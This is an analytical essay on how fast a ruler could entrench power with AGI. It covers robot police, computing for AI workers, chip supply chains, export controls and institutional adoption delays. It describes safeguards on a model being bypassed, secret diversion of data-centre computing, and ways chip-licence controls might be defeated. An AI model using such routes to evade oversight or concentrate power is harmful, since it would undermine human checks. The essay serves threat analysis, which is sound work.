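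In the last stage, microscopic machines would do the building. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Nobody knows how to build such machines, but they matter little to how soon a ruler could install a robot police force, because six doublings would multiply the starting number of robots by 64, which would probably be enough.

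### What it takes to double a whole economy

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a doubling time of about a year from much more detailed data. The US government regularly surveys businesses to find out what each industry buys from every other. Binder used the data for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and nobody invented anything new.

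To simplify the calculation, suppose an economy makes only one product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 90 cents of equipment to be in place. That leaves 50 cents to spend on new equipment, so the economy grows by 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in about 15 months.

With hundreds of industries, each of these amounts becomes a table of numbers:

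x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is a list of every industry's output, A gives the materials each industry uses, D the equipment it wears out, and K the equipment it needs, while g is the growth rate. An economy that makes too much steel and too few motors wastes the steel, so Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix.

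Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder's longer account, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, assumes a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years. With construction delays and more expensive mining, the doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

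These growth rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no such economy exists. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. The country has many shops and houses but few factories that make machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder works out how quickly this mix could change. Machinery and metal production could double within months. Electricity, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, would take about four years to double, then about two more to double again.

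In a simpler version of the model, a country that invests 13% of its output in an automated industry each year first doubles its economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% a year would still double it in about twelve years, because the new industry reinvests everything it makes.

### Why these estimates agree with Epoch's

Denain and Rivière's figures are compatible with Binder's, although they describe much faster growth. Going from 200,000 to 10 million humanoids a year in three years means that production doubles about every six months, while Binder's economy needs four years for its first doubling. A few new factories can double an output of 200,000 robots a year, but doubling the whole economy means building as many mines, power stations and steelworks as the country already has.

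Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. If production grew to 10 million robots a year within three years, the upper end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible, the total by then would be 7.5 million. If the rate then doubled during the fourth year, factories would make another 14 million, for a total of about 22 million, very close to Binder's figure. If the rate reached only 3 million a year and then doubled, the total after four years would be about 7 million.

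Part of the difference comes from who is in charge. In Binder's model, a planner directs every industry towards growth from the first day, while Denain and Rivière's ordinary managers have to compete for workers and parts. A ruler with AGI and emergency powers might do better than those managers, but probably wouldn't match a planner who never makes a mistake. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

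### Jobs that machines still can't do

Economists disagree most about what happens if machines can do almost everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, humans do the remaining tasks and improve only slowly, which limits the gains from automating the others. Automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and only 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. They call their draft very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation would happen. By contrast, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, because machines could then make more machines.

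Binder has a good reply to the worry that a few tasks not yet automated would hold back production. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers who used to do the other nineteen could help with it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works less well for tasks that take years to learn, at least until AI can coach people through them. It also doesn't help a ruler who wants robots for a task people might refuse to do, such as firing on a crowd, if that is the task robots still can't do.

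Physical work might not be automated for a long time. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are harder for computers than algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The gap comes from assuming that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power as cognitive ones, and that the supply of it grows by only about 22% a year. If the supply quadrupled every year instead, machines would take over physical work about 13 years from the same starting point.

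Robots also have much less data to learn from. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains that language models could learn from enormous amounts of text, whereas robots must collect most of their experience by trying things, which is slow and sometimes breaks them. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots still follow a script or a human operator. Binder thinks better AI will solve this, since people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s and the missing part is the controller. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* also leans towards thinking that today's humanoids are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies.

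If giving robots better "brains" takes years, those years count towards installation time only under MacAskill and Moorhouse's looser definition of AGI, which doesn't require the ability to do physical work.

### Parts from rival countries

No government controls the whole supply of robots. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and nearly 70% of the quadrupeds sold, according to Global Times. In late July, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and parts, An ninh Thủ đô reports. China has since announced that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies from 29 December, according to Global Times.

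Denain and Rivière's limits are for the world as a whole, so a country that can't trade with China would start from a much lower level. An American government would have to expand its own production of gears and motors or buy them from allies such as Japan. It would also need two years or more to build new factories, unless it converted car plants. A Chinese government would have most of what it needed at home. Robots and AI also depend on advanced chips, which are harder to replace than gears.

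This also affects response time. A foreign government that noticed a suspicious order for a million robot joints could refuse to export them. Buying ordinary factory robots through many companies would be harder to notice, especially during a boom when other buyers were doing the same.

### The cost of hurrying

Building robots faster makes each one more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar point out that manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over many years. If a factory had to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, it would add ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than usual, which would probably require technology nobody has.

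Delays also limit how much better management can help. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder gives a simple model in which equipment produces new equipment at a yearly rate k, but each new piece takes L years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL)

With no delay, raising k from 1 to 2 cuts the doubling time from about eight months to four. With a one-year delay, it cuts the doubling time only from 15 months to 10. Binder thinks production methods better suited to robots could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but only if construction is also much faster than it usually is now.

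A ruler might spend almost any amount to avoid losing power, so high costs alone wouldn't prevent a rush, but mistakes might. If a factory skips its usual checks and 200,000 robots leave with the same faulty joint or flaw in their security software, they could all fail on the same day. This is less likely with a human police force because its officers have different weaknesses.

### How many machines a ruler would need

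A ruler doesn't have to replace every officer, because most may obey. In the imaginary country with 2.2 million police and soldiers, the number of robots needed to cover the missing hours depends on how many refuse:

| Share who obey | People who refuse | Robots needed to cover their hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 220,000 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 1.1 million | 250,000 |
| None | 2.2 million | 500,000 |

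The ruler might need fewer still at first. Suppose 50 places matter most in a coup, such as the ruler's offices, the main armouries, the broadcasters and the largest data centres. Putting 400 robots at each would take 20,000, about half the number of humanoids that China says it made in the first half of 2026. The world can already make that many robots, but they wouldn't yet be any good at guarding these places.

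But the table models refusal as an individual decision, when many soldiers obey only because they expect everyone else to. A fairly small robot force could strengthen that expectation, since there is less point in refusing an order when a robot will carry it out anyway. While the robots are still being built, however, they could make refusal more likely. Police officers who learn that the government is building their replacements have a strong reason to refuse while they still can, and the government will need their help with the plan for at least another year.

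Guard duty also slows the growth of the robot population, because a robot posted outside a barracks isn't building other robots. If robots double every year, one robot becomes eight after three years, so each robot a ruler sets aside at the start means seven fewer by then. Posting 20,000 robots would leave the country with 140,000 fewer. That might be acceptable to a ruler who fears a coup next month, but not to one whose main worry is a foreign army three years from now.

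If AGI can already control robots well, a force of loyal police backed by autonomous drones might be ready in six to twelve months. A guard of tens of thousands of ground robots might take one to two years, with China at the faster end. Replacing most of a large country's police and soldiers might take three to five years. These are rough guesses, and they allow little time for trials. The hypothetical schedule given earlier allowed 24 months for building factories and a first batch of robots, which would be enough for the guard but not for full replacement. A ruler who began with the guard would still depend on human police for years, and would have to keep paying them, informing them and worrying about their opinions.

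## Control of computing and electricity

Enforcement by AI would depend on computing, because every AI that reads messages, directs robots or investigates suspects needs chips to run on. AI police wouldn't need pay, but they would stop working if someone switched off their chips. Control of the chips is also a means of enforcement, because whoever has it decides how many AI workers exist and whom they serve, and can punish a ministry, a newspaper or a foreign company that depends on AI by closing its account.

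### How many AI workers one data centre could run

Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November its computing equipment could draw about 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80% of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity, although Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw slightly more power. In June, Epoch AI projected that by July Colossus 2 would have as much computing power as 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

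In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the 480,000 H100-equivalents it used for serving its models. Those chips produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily total would equal the output of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human software work, which would lower the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was about 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million.

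Colossus 2 has about 2.3 times as much computing power, so on the same assumptions it could run about 16 million AI workers, each using about 60 watts.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) offers another way to count. It models how fast Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The 3.4 million Blackwells sold by the end of 2025 could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request involved reading 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it involved reading 128,000. If a Blackwell is worth about two and a half H100s, Colossus 2 has about 13% of that capacity. Dividing its output by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's software work gives the middle three rows here:

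| Method | AI workers at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Scale up the estimate for OpenAI | 16 million |
| Count tokens, reading 8,000 per request | 28 to 280 million |
| Count tokens, reading 25,000 per request | 8 to 84 million |
| Count tokens, reading 128,000 per request | 700,000 to 7 million |
| Assume each worker needs as much computing as a human brain | 250,000 |

AIs doing the work of a secret police force would have to process many long files, which would slow them down considerably. Before writing each token, the chip has to fetch stored data on everything the AI has read so far, so with long files it spends much of its time waiting on memory.

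These figures count only tasks that AI can already do. AGI could do the rest, but it might need a much larger model. If each worker needed ten times as much computing power, the same computers would run 1.6 million workers instead of 16 million, somewhat fewer than the 2.2 million police and soldiers in the imaginary country of 330 million people. Better software would raise the number again. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent AIs on 6% of its computing power, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

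Surveillance alone would take very little computing. Colossus 2, running Kimi on short extracts, would need about six minutes to read and take notes on everything those 330 million people say in a day.

### How long it takes to build more

According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents by October and 560,000 by April 2026. If it reached 1.1 million in July, the buildup would have taken 16 months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that building a site like the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years and a few thousand construction workers. The 18 months in the hypothetical lock-in schedule is therefore realistic if the ruler can get the chips and the electricity.

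Electricity could well take longer. Cooling and other equipment add roughly 20 to 40% to what the chips draw at peak, so Colossus 2 would need about 1,100 to 1,300 megawatts, or the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A country's whole electricity supply can't grow that fast. Even in Binder's model of a rapidly automating economy, the supply takes about four years to double.

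A ruler in a hurry could divert electricity from existing users. But each site the size of Colossus 2 would require cutting off users who together consume as much electricity as San Diego, and this would work only where the power lines could carry the load. Elsewhere, the ruler would have to build new lines or put generators next to the data centre.

A new chip factory takes years to build, but *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says that existing factories can start printing a new design within weeks. The paper estimates that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as the world already has, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has roughly doubled every year.

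AGI's quickest route to more computing would therefore be to design better chips for the existing factories. In the past, each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain if AI adds only thinking, since some of the past gains came from more laboratories and equipment. They still expect each doubling of research effort to more than double computing power per dollar. Even a brilliant design would take many months to make much difference, because the factories would have to adapt to it and then make enough of the chips.

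A government that wanted more AI chips would have to compete with other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, and it expects a shortage soon, especially for AI agents that work with long files. According to Quartz (2026), four companies building data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, 84% more than the year before. Epoch AI says AI investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year, and that expanding computing even faster would require dramatic economic changes. A government could outbid other customers for the chips now being made, but it couldn't get more than existing factories can produce until new ones were built.

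### Taking over data centres

Seizing a data centre would take much less time than building one. Stopping someone else from using a data centre is also much easier than putting it to work, since a few people could shut it down by cutting its power. To run an AI police force there, a government would need the AI's weights, the passwords, and engineers who know the system and are willing to help. This might take a few weeks if the staff cooperate and a few months if they don't, though these are guesses.

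Data center owners are in the best position to cut off an AI company's access to computing, and they are often separate companies. In Epoch AI's table, Amazon owns New Carlisle but Anthropic uses it, and Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, which belongs to a competitor. An owner could lock a tenant out in minutes by closing its accounts, although the tenant would probably sue.

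Tenants can protect themselves by renting from several owners and keeping copies of their models elsewhere. Anthropic's chips, for example, are spread across sites belonging to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. But if computing is as scarce as Epoch expects, a company that lost its largest site might find all the others full.

An owner could also divert some of its chips without telling anyone. On the middle estimate, 5% of Colossus 2 could run 800,000 AI workers, and customers would notice only slightly slower service, which they might blame on high demand. A government that seized the whole site would alarm all the customers at once. A ruler worried about how quickly others would respond might therefore do best to work with an owner who would keep the diversion secret.

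Governments can give orders to the owners of data centers on their territory, which can give a host country power over a foreign company's AI. For example, OpenAI will use a site in the United Arab Emirates owned by an Emirati company, G42. Epoch projects that the site will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the Emirati government seized the site by force, the United States could refuse to supply more chips, but it couldn't easily recover the chips already there.

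### How the United States cut off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kahn (2026) reported shortly after midnight that Anthropic had already disabled both models for everyone.

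Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had released the models only three days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models the same evening |
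| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 returns |

The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls.

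The United States used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. They can also cover giving a foreigner access inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known case of the United States using such powers against a particular frontier model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that lifted the controls, under which a licence is "no longer required" for either model.

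The government didn't always need an order to get a company to restrict a model. According to Sobhan, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month because the government asked it to.

The cut-off took less than a day because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could block its customers from using, and because Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. If it had refused, the government would have had to go to court, press the owners of the data centres or send people to switch off the machines. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance. An order to stop providing a service is much harder for a company to resist than a demand to provide one, which it can hold out against for months.

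The order gave the government no new AI workers, and Anthropic's customers could still use the company's older models or switch to a competitor. The same method couldn't recall a model like Kimi, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it.

Sobhan reports that some European politicians called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". A foreign ruler whose police force depended on Fable 5 would have lost that force that Friday evening. To avoid this risk, a regime would need its own copy of the weights on chips inside its borders.

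### Restricting chips instead of models

Export controls on chips work more slowly, because they leave a country with the chips it already has. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power, and one multiplies its capacity by 3.4 each year, the world rate, while the other can't add any. The first will have 3.4 times as much as the second after one year and about 12 times as much after two. Opponents who needed to stop a ruler within a few months would therefore get little help from a chip embargo.

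Smuggling reduces the effect further. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the computing power in the country and more than half of Colossus 2's. But a company presumably could not rely on smugglers to fill a huge data centre on schedule. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI.

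Chips could also help enforce the rules themselves. A chip could contain a secret key and use it to sign replies to a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after a request must come from a chip within 600 kilometres. An inspector couldn't tell from a slow reply whether the chip was far away or the network was busy, and would therefore need servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

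A stricter design would make the chip stop working unless it received a new licence every month. The manufacturer, or a government that could give it orders, could then shut down a distant data centre within a month without sending anyone there. This is the least tried of these routes, so nobody knows how well it would work against a determined state. Engineers might extract the keys or disable the check, and a country with its own chip industry could avoid such chips.

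The feature would also take time to spread, because older chips lack it. If every new chip had it from today and world capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, about 71% of the world's computing power would be on such chips after one year and about 91% after two. That would be too slow for a government to stop an attempt already under way. But a ruler who introduced the requirement before AGI, or anyone who stole the key that signs the licences, could control most of the world's AI by the time AGI arrived.

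### Who could cut off the supply

Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries, and a few of them dominate their stage of the work. How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on the stage:

| Stage | Leading companies and countries | What a cut-off would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | new generations of chips, over the following months |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Taiwan | most new AI chips, almost at once |
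| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | finished AI chips, once stocks ran out |
| Printing machines | ASML, Netherlands | new factories, over the following years |
| Chemicals and other equipment | several companies, Japan | production, once stocks ran out |

None of these cut-offs would stop a data centre that is already running. Most of the large ones Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, although its coverage is incomplete.

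The United States could stop Nvidia's sales quickly, but it couldn't quickly replace TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and South Korea's memory. China has a huge industrial base, but it would have to replace most of the supply chain to match the most advanced chips. A country starting from scratch would need to build the factories, their machines and the industries that supply those machines. AGI could help with the designs, but the factories would still take time to build. Doing all this in under five years would be surprising, at least before robots could do most of the construction.

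This makes it risky for one country to bid for world domination, because other countries can withhold something it needs. An American ruler who alarmed the Netherlands and Taiwan might lose access to new chips, even with the most data centres. Robot production is similarly vulnerable, because so many of the parts come from China.

How much that protects everyone else depends on what drives AI progress. Davidson and colleagues argue that if better software alone is enough for very fast progress, that progress would probably start in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share more of that power. If it needs many more factories, they think China and the Gulf states might play a large part because of their strong industry and looser regulation.

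A ruler who only wanted to control one country would be much less exposed. One large data centre might be enough to run its surveillance and much of its administration, and an embargo wouldn't remove the chips already installed there. Foreign governments would have to rely on sabotage, an attack or the centre's own workers to shut it down quickly.

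## Delays from procurement, law and organizational change

A government that had the AI, robots and data centres for an automated police force would still have to sign contracts, pass a law, connect the systems and get officers to rely on them. The hypothetical schedule allowed six months for the law and four for linking cameras and records. These periods may be far too short, because organisations have often taken decades to reorganise around a new technology.

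### Why useful inventions spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for long delays. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, it separates invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption, when people and firms decide to use the products. Narayanan's slides of the same name illustrate this with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

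Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning that base decisions about people on predictions about their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

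Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, which they could only learn to do by trial and error. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. They have to learn on real roads, where safety limits how much developers can expand each round of testing, whereas a chess program can learn in hours by playing against itself.

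Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI trained on a police force's files might not learn which informers lie or which captains ignore orders from headquarters.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the worst bottlenecks are usually outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the downsides of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

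### What the adoption figures measure

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they use AI, but many meant tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

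According to the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031, or by late 2029 if growth follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI only to write adverts the same as one that uses it for everything. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* looks at heavier use and finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

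None of these figures is about AGI. Firms may use AI for few tasks because they are slow to change, or because the AI can't yet do the other tasks well enough. Only the first problem would remain after AGI. Firms also adopt AI when they expect it to be profitable, whereas a ministry can adopt it on a minister's order.

### Why armies take years

An army is supposed to follow orders, but it still changes slowly. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes eight kinds of barrier, from technical problems and military culture to Congress, factories, testing and the need for human approval. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives examples of how long various changes took:

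| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | contract, 1992 | first system in service, 2008 | 16 years |
| US Army fitness test | start of work, 2013 | final version, 2025 | 12 years |
| Fire Scout unmanned helicopter | contract, 2012 | clearance for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| F-16 jets for Ukraine | agreement, May 2023 | first arrivals, August 2024 | 15 months |
| LUCAS attack drone | contract, summer 2025 | use in combat | under a year |

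The Fire Scout first flew only a year after the contract, and the other six years went to further development and testing. LUCAS took much less time because its maker reverse engineered an Iranian drone that had already worked in war. The company may have had as few as fifteen employees, and the contract was worth only $30 million.

An order from senior leaders doesn't guarantee fast delivery. In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, and most were a single model of drone that cost about $100,000 each, compared with under $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. One office was responsible for buying the aircraft and another for buying its munition.

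Soldiers can also have a new system and not use it. From 2014, the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units started leaving the drones behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft. A ruler might likewise receive favourable reports about an enforcement system that officers had quietly stopped using.

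*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article for the US Army War College, compares how different countries buy military AI. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use, while their adversaries adapt in six to eighteen months. When Russian operators find a weakness in the Lancet attack drone, its manufacturer responds within weeks.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Western figure is for developing a new system and the other is for adapting to what the enemy does. Ruzic also praises Replicator as a model of rapid development based on its planned timetable, but the program missed its target by a wide margin. Still, Western armies clearly spend years on reviews that Russia's army skips.

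### The Pentagon's attempt to hurry

The Pentagon is trying to remove many of these delays. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda issued on 9 January, including an AI strategy built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects". According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the project leaders must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, with the first demonstrations due in July. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying officials would start measuring how fast each project deploys AI.

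GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports the most ambitious target, which requires the armed forces to get the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also quotes Hegseth's call for offices to accept one another's security approvals more quickly, so that they don't have to repeat the checks.

Even if the Pentagon meets the 30-day target and makes the models available, its staff may not use them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that deploying a technology is different from its diffusion, and the ChatGPT users who ignored the thinking models already had access to them.

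The AI also needs data. The Pentagon's strategy (Department of War, 2026) gives the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and systems. A memorandum from May 2021 had already required them to keep such catalogues, so the Pentagon was still trying to collect them nearly five years later. According to Steckler, the manager of an Army AI project said in a 2024 interview that the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place".

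The Maven targeting system is better evidence for the Pentagon's optimism. Developers have worked on it since 2017, mostly using software that recognises objects in images. An official told Steckler's sources that this software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The system took years to build, but once its data and users were in place, a better AI could quickly make a large difference. A government that automated its police files and military planning before AGI could therefore benefit from AGI much sooner than one that started afterwards.

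### What a war would speed up

Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but since the Russian invasion it has sometimes taken two weeks. It can be hasty because most of its drones are cheap and have human pilots. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," but that wouldn't work for an AGI that commands the army.

Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to lower most of the barriers in the United States and remove some. Congress would stop arguing over budgets, and officials would worry less about procedure. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government set up a War Production Board within weeks and gave it sweeping power over industry. But even in a war, the country would still lack parts it can't make, and units would still need time to learn how to use new weapons. Haste also creates problems. The B-29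 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the US lost more of them to engine problems than to the enemy.

Smaller wars don't have the same effect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles, but these were delayed for years, and hundreds of people died as a result. Ruzic thinks other countries can copy some of Ukraine's methods, such as having engineers work alongside soldiers, but can't copy the whole system without facing a comparable threat. Competition between AI powers in peacetime would probably speed up procurement much less than an invasion would.

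A ruler could exaggerate a threat to get emergency powers. This might get a law passed, but officers who thought the emergency was fake would have no reason to take the risks that Ukrainians take.

### Hiring AGI instead of installing it

AGI might avoid many of the usual delays because an organisation could treat it as a new employee, without reorganising around it. AGI could read the manuals, ask colleagues about anything that isn't written down, and use the same software as everyone else. It could also do most of the work of adopting AI, by drafting contracts, cleaning up data, connecting old databases and training staff.

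The comparison with electricity has a serious problem. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their machines for electric motors, but AGI could propose a thousand layouts and simulate them all. Owners would still have to try the best ones, which might take months, but probably not 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that better AI would remove the bottlenecks. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends largely on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design, although they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat AGI as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve human institutions and leave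 only progress.

AGI could work within an existing ministry if it had a login and permission to act, though permission would be harder to get. A ministry might let a new recruit summarise reports on the first day, but it wouldn't let even a very able recruit command a regiment. So the comparison with an employee fits office work but is a poor guide to how soon AGI would get the powers a ruler would most want to hand over.

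### A few organisations instead of a whole economy

Control of the army, the police, the interior ministry, the main communications companies and a few data centres might be enough for a ruler to entrench a regime, even if many businesses don't use AI.

The number of organisations the ruler needs greatly affects how long this takes, because the system isn't ready until the slowest one is. Suppose each organisation has an 80% chance of being ready within a year, and their delays are independent. The chance that all of them are ready by then is 33% if the ruler needs five, but 1% if the ruler needs twenty.

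These are also the kind of high-stakes organisations where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption. Part of the reason is that hospitals and insurers have to worry about harming people by mistake. Some governments worry much less about this, as the police in Xinjiang showed. A ruler indifferent to the public could skip much of the safety testing, but would still want to test whether an AI might shoot a loyal general or obey a disloyal one.

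The rest of the economy matters more if the plan requires millions of robots. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every year or so, even under heavy regulation, according to Moorhouse's interview with him. He also thinks countries would struggle to hold back growth for long, because competitors that didn't would overtake them. If so, slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. In the simpler version of his model, a country that invests very little in automated industry doubles its economy about seven years later than one that invests heavily.

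A seven-year delay matters a great deal to the ruler's opponents because several elections could take place in that time, even if it hardly matters to the question of whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. Competition might not shorten the delay if the main rivals agreed on limits and could check that everyone was keeping to them.

### Would authoritarian states move faster?

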